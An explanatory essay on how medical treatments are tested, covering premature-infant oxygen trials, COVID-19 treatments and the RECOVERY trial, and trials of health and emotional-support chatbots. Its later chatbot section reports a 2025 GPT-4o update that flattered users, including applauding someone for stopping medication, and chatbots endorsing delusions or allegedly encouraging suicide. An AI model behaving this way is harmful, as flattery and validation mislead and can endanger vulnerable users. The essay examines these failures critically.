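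In SUPPORT, the lower oxygen target halved severe eye disease and raised the death rate by about a quarter. The trial's main outcome combined the two and showed no clear difference because the effects cancelled out. The Canadian trial alone would have suggested that the choice of target hardly mattered. In the pooled data, the risk of death was 17% higher with the lower target (95% confidence interval 4% to 31%), according to *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia*, and severe bowel disease was a third more common.

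For every 1,000 babies, the lower oxygen target led to about 28 more deaths and 40 fewer treatments for eye disease. But blindness rates did not differ between the groups, probably because treatment now saves the sight of most eyes that would once have gone blind. Anyone who used eye treatment as a surrogate for blindness would have overestimated the benefit of less oxygen.

The size of the effect on deaths is less certain. Two of the trials stopped early, which may have exaggerated it. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Lower and higher oxygen saturation targets result in equal but contrasting outcomes* notes that babies in the lower-target group often had more oxygen than intended, which would have hidden part of any real difference.

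Many hospitals in poorer countries still lack the equipment to control oxygen. *Oxygen blenders for prevention of retinopathy of prematurity are highly cost-effective*, a 2026 study from Uganda, cites an estimate that the disease blinded or severely impaired 20,000 infants in 2010. In poorer countries, as in the 1940s, the disease affects larger and more mature babies than it now does in rich countries.

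### What SUPPORT told parents

In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded research on people, told the University of Alabama that the consent forms for SUPPORT had failed to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks", including blindness and death. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* reports that the investigation followed an anonymous complaint by parents.

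The regulator based its case partly on the trial's design. The investigators had chosen death and severe eye disease as the main outcome, so they knew that the amount of oxygen might affect both. Observational data had also suggested before the trial that low oxygen might increase deaths, according to *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science*, a paper on the five trials.

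The investigators replied that both targets lay within the range doctors already used, so joining the trial added no foreseeable risk. They also argued that, when the trial began, no evidence showed a difference in survival within that range (*Comparative effectiveness research*). The editor of the journal that published SUPPORT, the heads of government funding agencies and many bioethicists defended the investigators (*Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*).

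Informed experts disagreed and neither target had been proven safer, which made the trial justifiable but did not make its risks unforeseeable. Joining could also change a baby's care, even though both targets were already in use. A doctor who would have aimed for 90% might instead have had to aim for 87% or 93%, and the difference turned out to matter. Babies in the trial may have been no worse off on average than others, but each parent was deciding for their own baby.

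The investigators' defenders could fairly complain of a double standard. Outside the trial, a doctor could choose either target without telling parents that the choice might affect survival. Day makes a similar complaint about a man whom the Cooperative Study had assigned to routine oxygen in 1953. He went blind and in 1980 won $2.88 million, although babies at most American hospitals were receiving the same treatment outside any trial. But parents who are told too little in ordinary care should be told more, and SUPPORT's forms could have explained in a few sentences that doctors disagreed about how much oxygen was best, that too much might damage a baby's eyes and too little might kill, and that the trial would compare how often each happened.

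## COVID-19 treatments given with and without a comparison group

Doctors took more than half a century to find out how much oxygen premature babies need, but when COVID-19 reached hospitals in early 2020, they had to choose treatments within weeks, before anyone had shown that any drug reduced deaths. About 26% of patients admitted to British hospitals with the disease in the first half of that year died, as did more than 37% of those on ventilators (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*).

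American regulators let doctors give promising treatments to large numbers of patients without a comparison group. British researchers built a randomised trial called RECOVERY into ordinary hospital care. Doctors in both countries used hydroxychloroquine and plasma from recovered patients, so we can compare what doctors learned from each approach.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the emergency standard

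Hydroxychloroquine is a cheap, decades-old drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised it and a close relative, chloroquine, for emergency use in hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. The evidence, which the FDA (2020) described in a memorandum published in June, was weak. The drugs blocked the virus in cell cultures. A brief report on 100 patients in China described better recoveries than in an unspecified comparison group. French researchers found that the amount of virus fell faster in 20 treated patients than in others, but they had not assigned the treatment at random. The amount of virus was also a surrogate outcome, though FDA staff thought it reasonable to expect, from experience with other viruses, that less virus would mean less illness.

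American law has required proof from well-controlled investigations for ordinary drug approval since 1962. The standard for emergency use is much lower. The FDA must find it "reasonable to believe" that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. It has to consider well-controlled trials only "if available". Almost any drug that experts disagree about may be effective, so this standard can exclude hopeless products but can't identify useful ones. Neither condition requires anyone to collect better evidence, whereas conditional approval would.

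The FDA also had to deal with doctors already prescribing the drugs widely, which made it harder to keep enough for patients with other diseases and for trials.

On 15 June the FDA withdrew the authorisation. Its pharmacologists had found a mistake in the argument from cell cultures. Earlier researchers had compared the concentration needed in the culture fluid with the total amount of drug that builds up in the lungs, when they should have compared it with the far lower concentration of free drug in the patient's plasma. The drugs were unlikely to affect the virus at the authorised doses, and doses high enough to do so would have been toxic. In a randomised trial of 150 patients, those given hydroxychloroquine had not cleared the virus any sooner. The FDA also cited reports of heart problems and a large randomised trial, RECOVERY, in which the drug had not reduced deaths.

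### How RECOVERY worked

Researchers at the University of Oxford began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient ten days later. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, describe how it ran. For the first drugs, the procedure was:

1. A doctor asked a hospital patient with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, or the patient's representative, for consent.
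2. The doctor filled in a short online form about the patient's age, other illnesses and need for oxygen or a ventilator. The form also asked which of the trial's drugs the hospital had, and whether the patient clearly needed or clearly had to avoid any of them. Those drugs were then ruled out for that patient.
3. A computer assigned the patient at random to usual care alone, or to usual care plus one of the remaining drugs.
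4. The doctor prescribed the drug. There was no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting what.
5. Staff filled in one more form when the patient went home, died or reached 28 days. The researchers took further information from national health records.

Under the second step, patients entered a comparison only if their own doctor was unsure about the drug. This applied equipoise to one patient at a time.

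The main outcome was death within 28 days, which takes little judgment to record, so the lack of blinding mattered less than it would have in a trial of lobotomy. The researchers collected no laboratory measurements, which kept the work manageable for busy wards. About one in ten patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Britain joined the trial during the first wave, with more than 400 joining on some days in April.

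RECOVERY began with four drugs, and the computer assigned two patients to usual care for every one it assigned to each drug. By mid-May about a quarter of the patients were dying. At that rate, 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 on usual care would give a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Four separate trials of this size would need 24,000 patients, but a single trial with one shared comparison group would need only 12,000 if every patient were eligible for every drug.

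Assigning a patient to one drug left fewer patients to test the others, so the researchers added most later treatments through separate random assignments. The same patient could be assigned to plasma or no plasma, and then to aspirin or no aspirin.

An independent committee reviewed the results about every two weeks and kept them from the researchers. It had no fixed rule for stopping. It had to judge when the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment around the world.

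### Dexamethasone

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. Many guidelines advised against steroids for COVID-19, yet up to half of patients in some groups received them. RECOVERY assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. The table shows how many died within 28 days, with rate ratios adjusted for age because the dexamethasone group happened to be about a year older.

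| Support when the patient joined | Dexamethasone | Usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| No oxygen | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

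Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 24 on oxygen alone. It didn't help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, though the data are consistent with anything from 8% fewer deaths to 55% more. The benefit rose steadily with the severity of illness, and chance alone would produce so strong a trend less than one time in a thousand. Horby and colleagues suggest that inflammation causes most of the damage late in the disease, while early on the body still has to fight the virus.

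Doctors would have found it very hard to discover this from their own patients. Suppose a hospital gave dexamethasone to everyone on a ventilator and to nobody else. At the rates in the table, 29.3% of the treated patients would die, compared with 14.0% of the patients who needed no oxygen, so the drug would appear to double the death rate even though it was saving lives.

The committee saw signs of the benefit and the possible harm on 28 May. It waited for complete follow-up because a hasty announcement might have led doctors to give the drug to the wrong patients. Enrolment closed on 8 June, the researchers announced the result on 16 June, and British hospitals adopted the treatment the same day. A later RECOVERY paper, *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*, notes that higher doses had harmed patients who were short of oxygen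 but did not need help with breathing.

### The pressure to stop testing hydroxychloroquine

The RECOVERY trial's comparison of hydroxychloroquine with usual care nearly ended too soon. In mid-May slightly more patients were dying on the drug, but the difference could easily have been chance. On 22 May *The Lancet* published an analysis of an international patient registry, in which people who took hydroxychloroquine died at a 34% higher rate (95% confidence interval 22% to 46%). These patients had not been randomly assigned to treatments, but Britain's drug regulator still told the researchers to stop enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine comparison immediately.

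The committee reviewed its own data over a holiday weekend and refused to show the regulator the death rates, fearing that a leak would end the trial before it produced a clear result. The regulator let enrolment continue. By 4 June the committee had enough data to rule out even a modest benefit, and the researchers stopped giving the drug the next day. The registry paper was retracted around the same time.

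In *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) report that 27.0% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died (421 of 1,561), compared with 25.0% of those on usual care (790 of 3,155). The rate ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). Patients on the drug also had a longer median hospital stay, 16 days instead of 13. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 randomised trials with 18,540 patients and found a similar ratio for deaths, 1.08, and 24% more serious adverse events. The drug was probably slightly harmful, so the hopeful early reports were wrong, and the registry had greatly exaggerated the danger.

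### Plasma for 100,000 patients

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains antibodies that might help someone who is still ill, and doctors had used it since the 1918 influenza pandemic. In April 2020 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, began running a national programme to provide it outside clinical trials. The organisers planned for 5,000 patients. By late August they had enrolled 105,717, according to Gustafson, Patel and colleagues (2022) in *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*.

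The programme's main purpose was to provide access, and it had no untreated group. To look for a benefit, the investigators measured the antibodies in stored samples of some of the plasma and compared patients who had received many antibodies with those who had received few. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol of a later trial, explains that if antibodies help, more of them should help more. This was better than comparing treated patients with untreated ones, because doctors could hardly choose who got high-antibody plasma before anyone had measured the antibodies.

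But the comparison had two weaknesses. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University pointed out that as the programme went on, antibody levels in the plasma rose, but new patients were also younger and healthier and received plasma sooner. Patients given more antibodies may therefore have survived more often for those reasons. Even without this problem, comparing strong and weak plasma could not show that either was better than none.

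On 23 August 2020 the FDA authorised convalescent plasma for emergency use. Announcing the decision, President Donald Trump said that plasma had been "proven to reduce mortality by 35%", and the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that it would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (2020) traces several possible sources for the figure. The simplest is the death rate within seven days, which was 8.9% for patients given the strongest plasma and 13.7% for those given the weakest. That is a relative reduction of 35%, but an absolute reduction of 4.8 percentage points, or about five patients in 100. Hahn's figure was about seven times that difference, and it exceeded the total number of deaths, since fewer than 14 in 100 patients died even with the weakest plasma.

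Hahn apologised within two days, and PBS NewsHour's *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (2020) quotes him calling the criticism "entirely justified". But he corrected only the arithmetic, and the smaller figure still came from a non-randomised comparison in which everyone had received plasma. On 1 September a National Institutes of Health panel concluded that there were not enough data to recommend for or against the treatment.

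RECOVERY had begun testing plasma in May. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021) report in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* that 1,399 of 5,795 patients given plasma died within 28 days, compared with 1,408 of 5,763 on usual care, or 24% in both groups. The rate ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.07), so plasma could have prevented or caused at most about two deaths per 100 patients.

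Some supporters of plasma thought it would work only if it was rich in antibodies or given early. RECOVERY's minimum antibody level was well above the FDA's threshold for high-antibody plasma, and plasma didn't improve survival even among patients who had been ill for four days or less. The trial included only hospital patients, so plasma might still help people who are not yet ill enough to be admitted.

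Ten smaller randomised trials, with 1,495 patients in total, had produced an encouraging combined rate ratio of 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.04. When Abani and colleagues added RECOVERY's patients, the ratio rose to 0.98. The result also spared other patients from further testing, as six days after RECOVERY's paper appeared in March 2021, the monitors of *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* recommended that it stop enrolling.

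### The case for access

The people who ran the American programme had good reasons for running it. Their patients were in danger of dying, no drug was known to save them, and fewer than 1% had a reaction to the transfusion. Many patients lived far from any hospital running a trial. Arturo Casadevall, a senior investigator in the programme, supported the August authorisation because understaffed hospitals that served poorer patients had struggled with the earlier paperwork.

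Critics feared that access to convalescent plasma under the emergency authorisation would make trials harder to complete. David Boulware, an infectious disease specialist, predicted that people who had heard that plasma saved 35% of lives would not join a trial in which they might not get it. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, reply that the opposite happened. Researchers conducted two randomised trials of plasma before the authorisation and 18 in the year after it, perhaps because the authorisation drew attention to the treatment.

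That count is weak evidence. The later period was much longer, and researchers would have started more trials as the pandemic went on, regardless of what the FDA did. The number of trials also matters less than the number of patients in them. The ten trials that preceded RECOVERY's result averaged 150 patients each, far too few to detect a moderate benefit.

Access and randomisation were also more compatible than this dispute suggests. Boulware reported that his area was using all the plasma it could get. Some patients had to go without it anyway, so Hill's argument for randomising scarce streptomycin also applied to plasma. Gustafson and colleagues ask whether hospitals needed the access programme because they could not run trials, or whether the programme kept them from starting any. Britain's single national health service and linked records gave it an advantage in running trials. But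 the American programme mainly lacked random assignment. It had already recruited nearly 14,000 physicians at 2,780 facilities, according to Mayo Clinic's *Expanded Access Program for Convalescent Plasma discontinues enrollment as FDA authorizes its emergency use*, and it was recording which patients died.

A better objection to randomising is that some people in the comparison group may die for lack of a treatment that works. If RECOVERY's estimates for the steroid dexamethasone are right, about 190 more of the patients on ventilators or oxygen who were assigned to usual care would have lived at least 28 days if they had received the drug. But nobody could have known in advance which group would do better, and with hydroxychloroquine, the patients assigned to usual care were probably better off. Without the trial, many doctors would have kept following guidelines that advised against steroids.

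### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

American doctors had already gone years without knowing whether a treatment worked because patients could get it outside trials. Very high doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells but also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood. From the 1980s, oncologists therefore collected marrow or blood stem cells from women with breast cancer, gave the women the high dose and then returned the cells. These women lived longer than earlier patients on ordinary chemotherapy. But doctors had chosen women who were fairly young and fit, often with tumours that had already responded to treatment, so selection bias could explain the difference.

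Many insurers refused to pay for an experimental treatment. In 1993 a California jury ordered one of them, Health Net, to pay $89 million after it refused to cover a woman's transplant, and other insurers became more willing to pay. Tens of thousands of women had transplants during the 1990s. A woman who believed in the treatment had little reason to join a trial that might assign her to ordinary chemotherapy.

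An American trial reported by Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues in 2000 took about seven years to randomise 199 women whose cancer had spread. After three years, 32% of the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of the women on ordinary chemotherapy. Other trials also found no survival benefit. The exception came from Werner Bezwoda in South Africa, who turned out to have falsified results. By then, many women had gone through a gruelling and sometimes fatal treatment with no survival benefit.

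### Randomising during deployment

Giving a treatment without a comparison group leaves fewer patients for a trial that has one. Someone who has already received the treatment cannot join the group that goes without it, and someone who is certain to get it is less likely to agree to random assignment. RECOVERY's plan called for about 6,000 patients per drug, under 6% of the number enrolled in the American plasma programme. Even with the 5,000 patients it first planned for, the programme would have had about a 95% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths if it had randomly assigned half of them to receive plasma and a quarter of the others had died.

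The best time to randomise is at the start of deployment, when supplies are usually short and few people have strong expectations. If a treatment is too popular to withhold, organisers can still choose at random which hospitals receive it first and compare them with those that are waiting. This works only if the effects appear before the waiting hospitals receive the treatment, and if treating one group does not affect the other. Smallpox inoculation did not meet the second condition, because an inoculated person could infect neighbours.

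## Chatbots used for medical advice and emotional support

Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone had run a test comparable to the RECOVERY trial, which began in the first weeks of Britain's COVID-19 epidemic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), the first chatbot of this kind to show clinical results in a published trial was Therabot, whose results appeared in March 2025. By then ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

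ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce appropriate replies. People use it for homework and spreadsheets, but also for medical questions and emotional support. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and that over 40 million do so every day. In a December 2025 OpenAI survey, three in five American adults said they had used AI for health questions in the previous three months, according to Healthcare Dive.

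Many people also use chatbots for emotional support. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and that 4% did so daily. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. More than nine in ten of those users called the advice helpful.

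Most trials have tested specialised products. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that these trials did not examine general-purpose chatbots, and that people use digital mental health programs much less in ordinary life than in trials.

### Accurate models and their users

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

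These are large differences, and judging whether a diagnosis is correct depends less on opinion than the ratings lobotomy's promoters gave their own patients. But the patients were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. A published case also has a definite answer and a full set of findings, while many people who consult a doctor have nothing seriously wrong or describe their symptoms badly. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and found that most of the evidence likewise came from benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert panels.

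*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from Oxford University, measured how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people ask language models for medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

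When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. Many left out important details, and some ignored the model's correct suggestion. Software that played the patient did better than real people, so testing with simulated conversations would not have revealed the problem.

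The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or with more panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones reply with more follow-up questions. The study therefore doesn't settle how well people do with the chatbots of late 2026, but it does show that a model's own score can't replace measuring how well people do when they use it.

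*The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 16 physicians graded 888 chatbot answers to questions written to resemble those patients ask. The answers came from four models, and the physicians rated between 21.6% and 43.2% of each model's answers problematic. They rated 13.5% of the answers from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, unsafe. The study can't show how many people would have acted on the bad answers, or what they would have found without a chatbot.

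### The Kenyan clinic trials

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark comes with a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

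*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and the other worked for Nairobi County.

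A trial followed, led mainly by outside researchers. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

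After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. For an outcome this rare, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a rate ratio. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the share of patients who saw an officer with AI varied so much between clinics. At one clinic 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker people, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

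The written records improved much more clearly. Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71) in notes from the AI group. But the tool reads the notes and flags gaps in them, so officers may have written better notes without treating patients much better, and a reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell the difference. Prescribing for fever, which was measured separately, hardly changed.

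The tool did not appear to cause serious harm, though a panel rated about 4% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Only 6 patients died and 27 went to hospital, too few for a useful comparison. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on such events could require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The trial also provides little evidence about patients who consult a chatbot alone, because at Penda a trained person examined the patient and could reject the advice.

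### Trials of emotional support

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot and trained it on conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and randomly gave 106 of them access for four weeks, while the other 104 waited. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression.

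That figure measures only how much the users changed during the trial. The trial's report in *NEJM AI*, by Heinz and colleagues (2025), also compares them with people on a waiting list. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the average fell by 7.9 points in eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so people without the chatbot improved more than half as much. The 3.7-point difference is still a considerable benefit if it is due to Therabot.

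Some of the benefit may have come from expectation, since participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they were on the waiting list. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also can't show whether it works better than a workbook or a weekly phone call. Staff supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, so the trial tested a chatbot monitored by clinicians, which most people don't have at home.

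A longer trial, described by Yesil (2026) in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, found no clear benefit. Its investigators enrolled 400 pregnant women and new parents from American ethnic and racial minorities, and gave half of them a maternal health chatbot and the other half monthly children's books. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points in anxiety (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and by 0.23 points in depression, in the chatbot's favour (−1.05 to 0.59 on the scale Therabot's investigators used). This rules out an average benefit close to Therabot's. But participants did not have to be anxious or depressed to join, so many had little room to improve, and those offered the chatbot may not have kept using it throughout the year.

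In a trial published in April 2026, distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators still thought the platform was best used for early help or alongside other care. The result doesn't extend to individual therapy or to people with severe illness.

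Many of the newest trials are too small to give conclusive results. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) divides 45 students among a website, a simpler chatbot and a generative one that teaches mindfulness. With 15 people in each group, a trial is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, about one standard deviation. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot with 30 participants. Pilots like these can show whether people will use a product, which investigators need to know before they pay for a larger trial.

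### Loneliness and dependence

The largest of the early experiments on an ordinary chatbot came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, speak with a chatbot that had a neutral voice or speak with one that had a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

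Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. This difference is tiny, and adjusting for time makes it harder to interpret, because people used the expressive voice for longer (6.2 minutes a day) than text (4.4 minutes). If longer use makes people lonelier, the adjustment hides any loneliness the voice causes by leading people to use ChatGPT for longer.

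Newspapers took more interest in the heavy users, who ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Nobody had assigned them to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Similarly, the sickest premature babies had received the most oxygen. The maternal trial had the same problem: mothers who used the chatbot more were more anxious, and its investigators couldn't tell which came first. To find out whether heavy use causes these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot for five minutes or an hour a day.

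### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

While researchers were running month-long trials, OpenAI was changing ChatGPT every few weeks. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them to an absurd degree. Users posted conversations in which it praised ridiculous business plans and applauded a person for giving up medication. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May. (Sycophancy is the researchers' word for this behaviour.)

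Developers adjust a model by rewarding some answers over others. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the company believed the new reward had weakened an existing one that limited flattery.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release:

- Its standard tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as safety, generally looked good.
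- In A/B tests, which give a small random share of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers who had simply talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests before release measured flattery. Testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

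The A/B test was properly randomised and had far more participants than any trial in this section. It failed because it used approval as a surrogate outcome. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and people may like a flattering answer that is bad for them, so a larger test would have given the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

The testers' doubts were weak evidence, since they were a few people's unquantified impressions. But they concerned something no test covered, and a short delay would have done little harm. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for holding back a release even when the metrics are good, and it has added tests for flattery.

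OpenAI easily withdrew an update after four days, but had more trouble removing a whole model. When it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as they would for a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Signs of harm

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often its users show signs of crisis. The last column applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

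| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI acknowledged that such rare events are hard to count. If its software wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, mistakes would make up two-thirds of a rate of 0.15%. The numbers also don't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any group of hundreds of millions of users will include many people in danger.

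*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies in which models could respond appropriately to an explicit crisis, and others in which they gave formulaic replies or endorsed delusions. According to the paper, nobody knows where the gap between laboratory and real-world performance arises, because developers commonly test on invented conversations or single messages. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

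The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By January 2026 the company faced multiple suits from people who say relatives harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and some states had banned chatbots from offering therapy.

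Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, attracted many teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the characters. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court decided what had caused the deaths. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million at auction for the platform, which is to continue operating.

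The company closed the chats to all its teenage users at about the same time, which left no comparison group. If it had closed them to a randomly chosen half a few weeks before the rest, it could have learned whether the ban led teenagers to sleep better, see more of their friends or become more distressed.

### The net effect

One cannot tell from the lawsuits whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have left conversations behind. There would be about 7,200 more deaths a year if ChatGPT caused one extra death for every twenty of these than if it prevented one in twenty, but in both cases grieving families would find disturbing messages on a phone.

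The best case reports can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous replies to someone in distress, which is reason enough to fix it, but they can't show how often this happens. According to SmarterArticles, a review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers lists 22 types of harm from these chatbots but finds that it remains unclear how often problems such as flattery occur and how they affect users.

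Reports of benefit have the same weakness. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She may well be right, but the trial of the same tool found no clear reduction in treatment failures. Cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide don't appear in lawsuits, and most of those people probably tell nobody.

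User numbers are no better as a guide to whether chatbots help people. They show that people want the service, often because they can't afford or reach anything else, and the April update showed that people can prefer a version that is worse for them.

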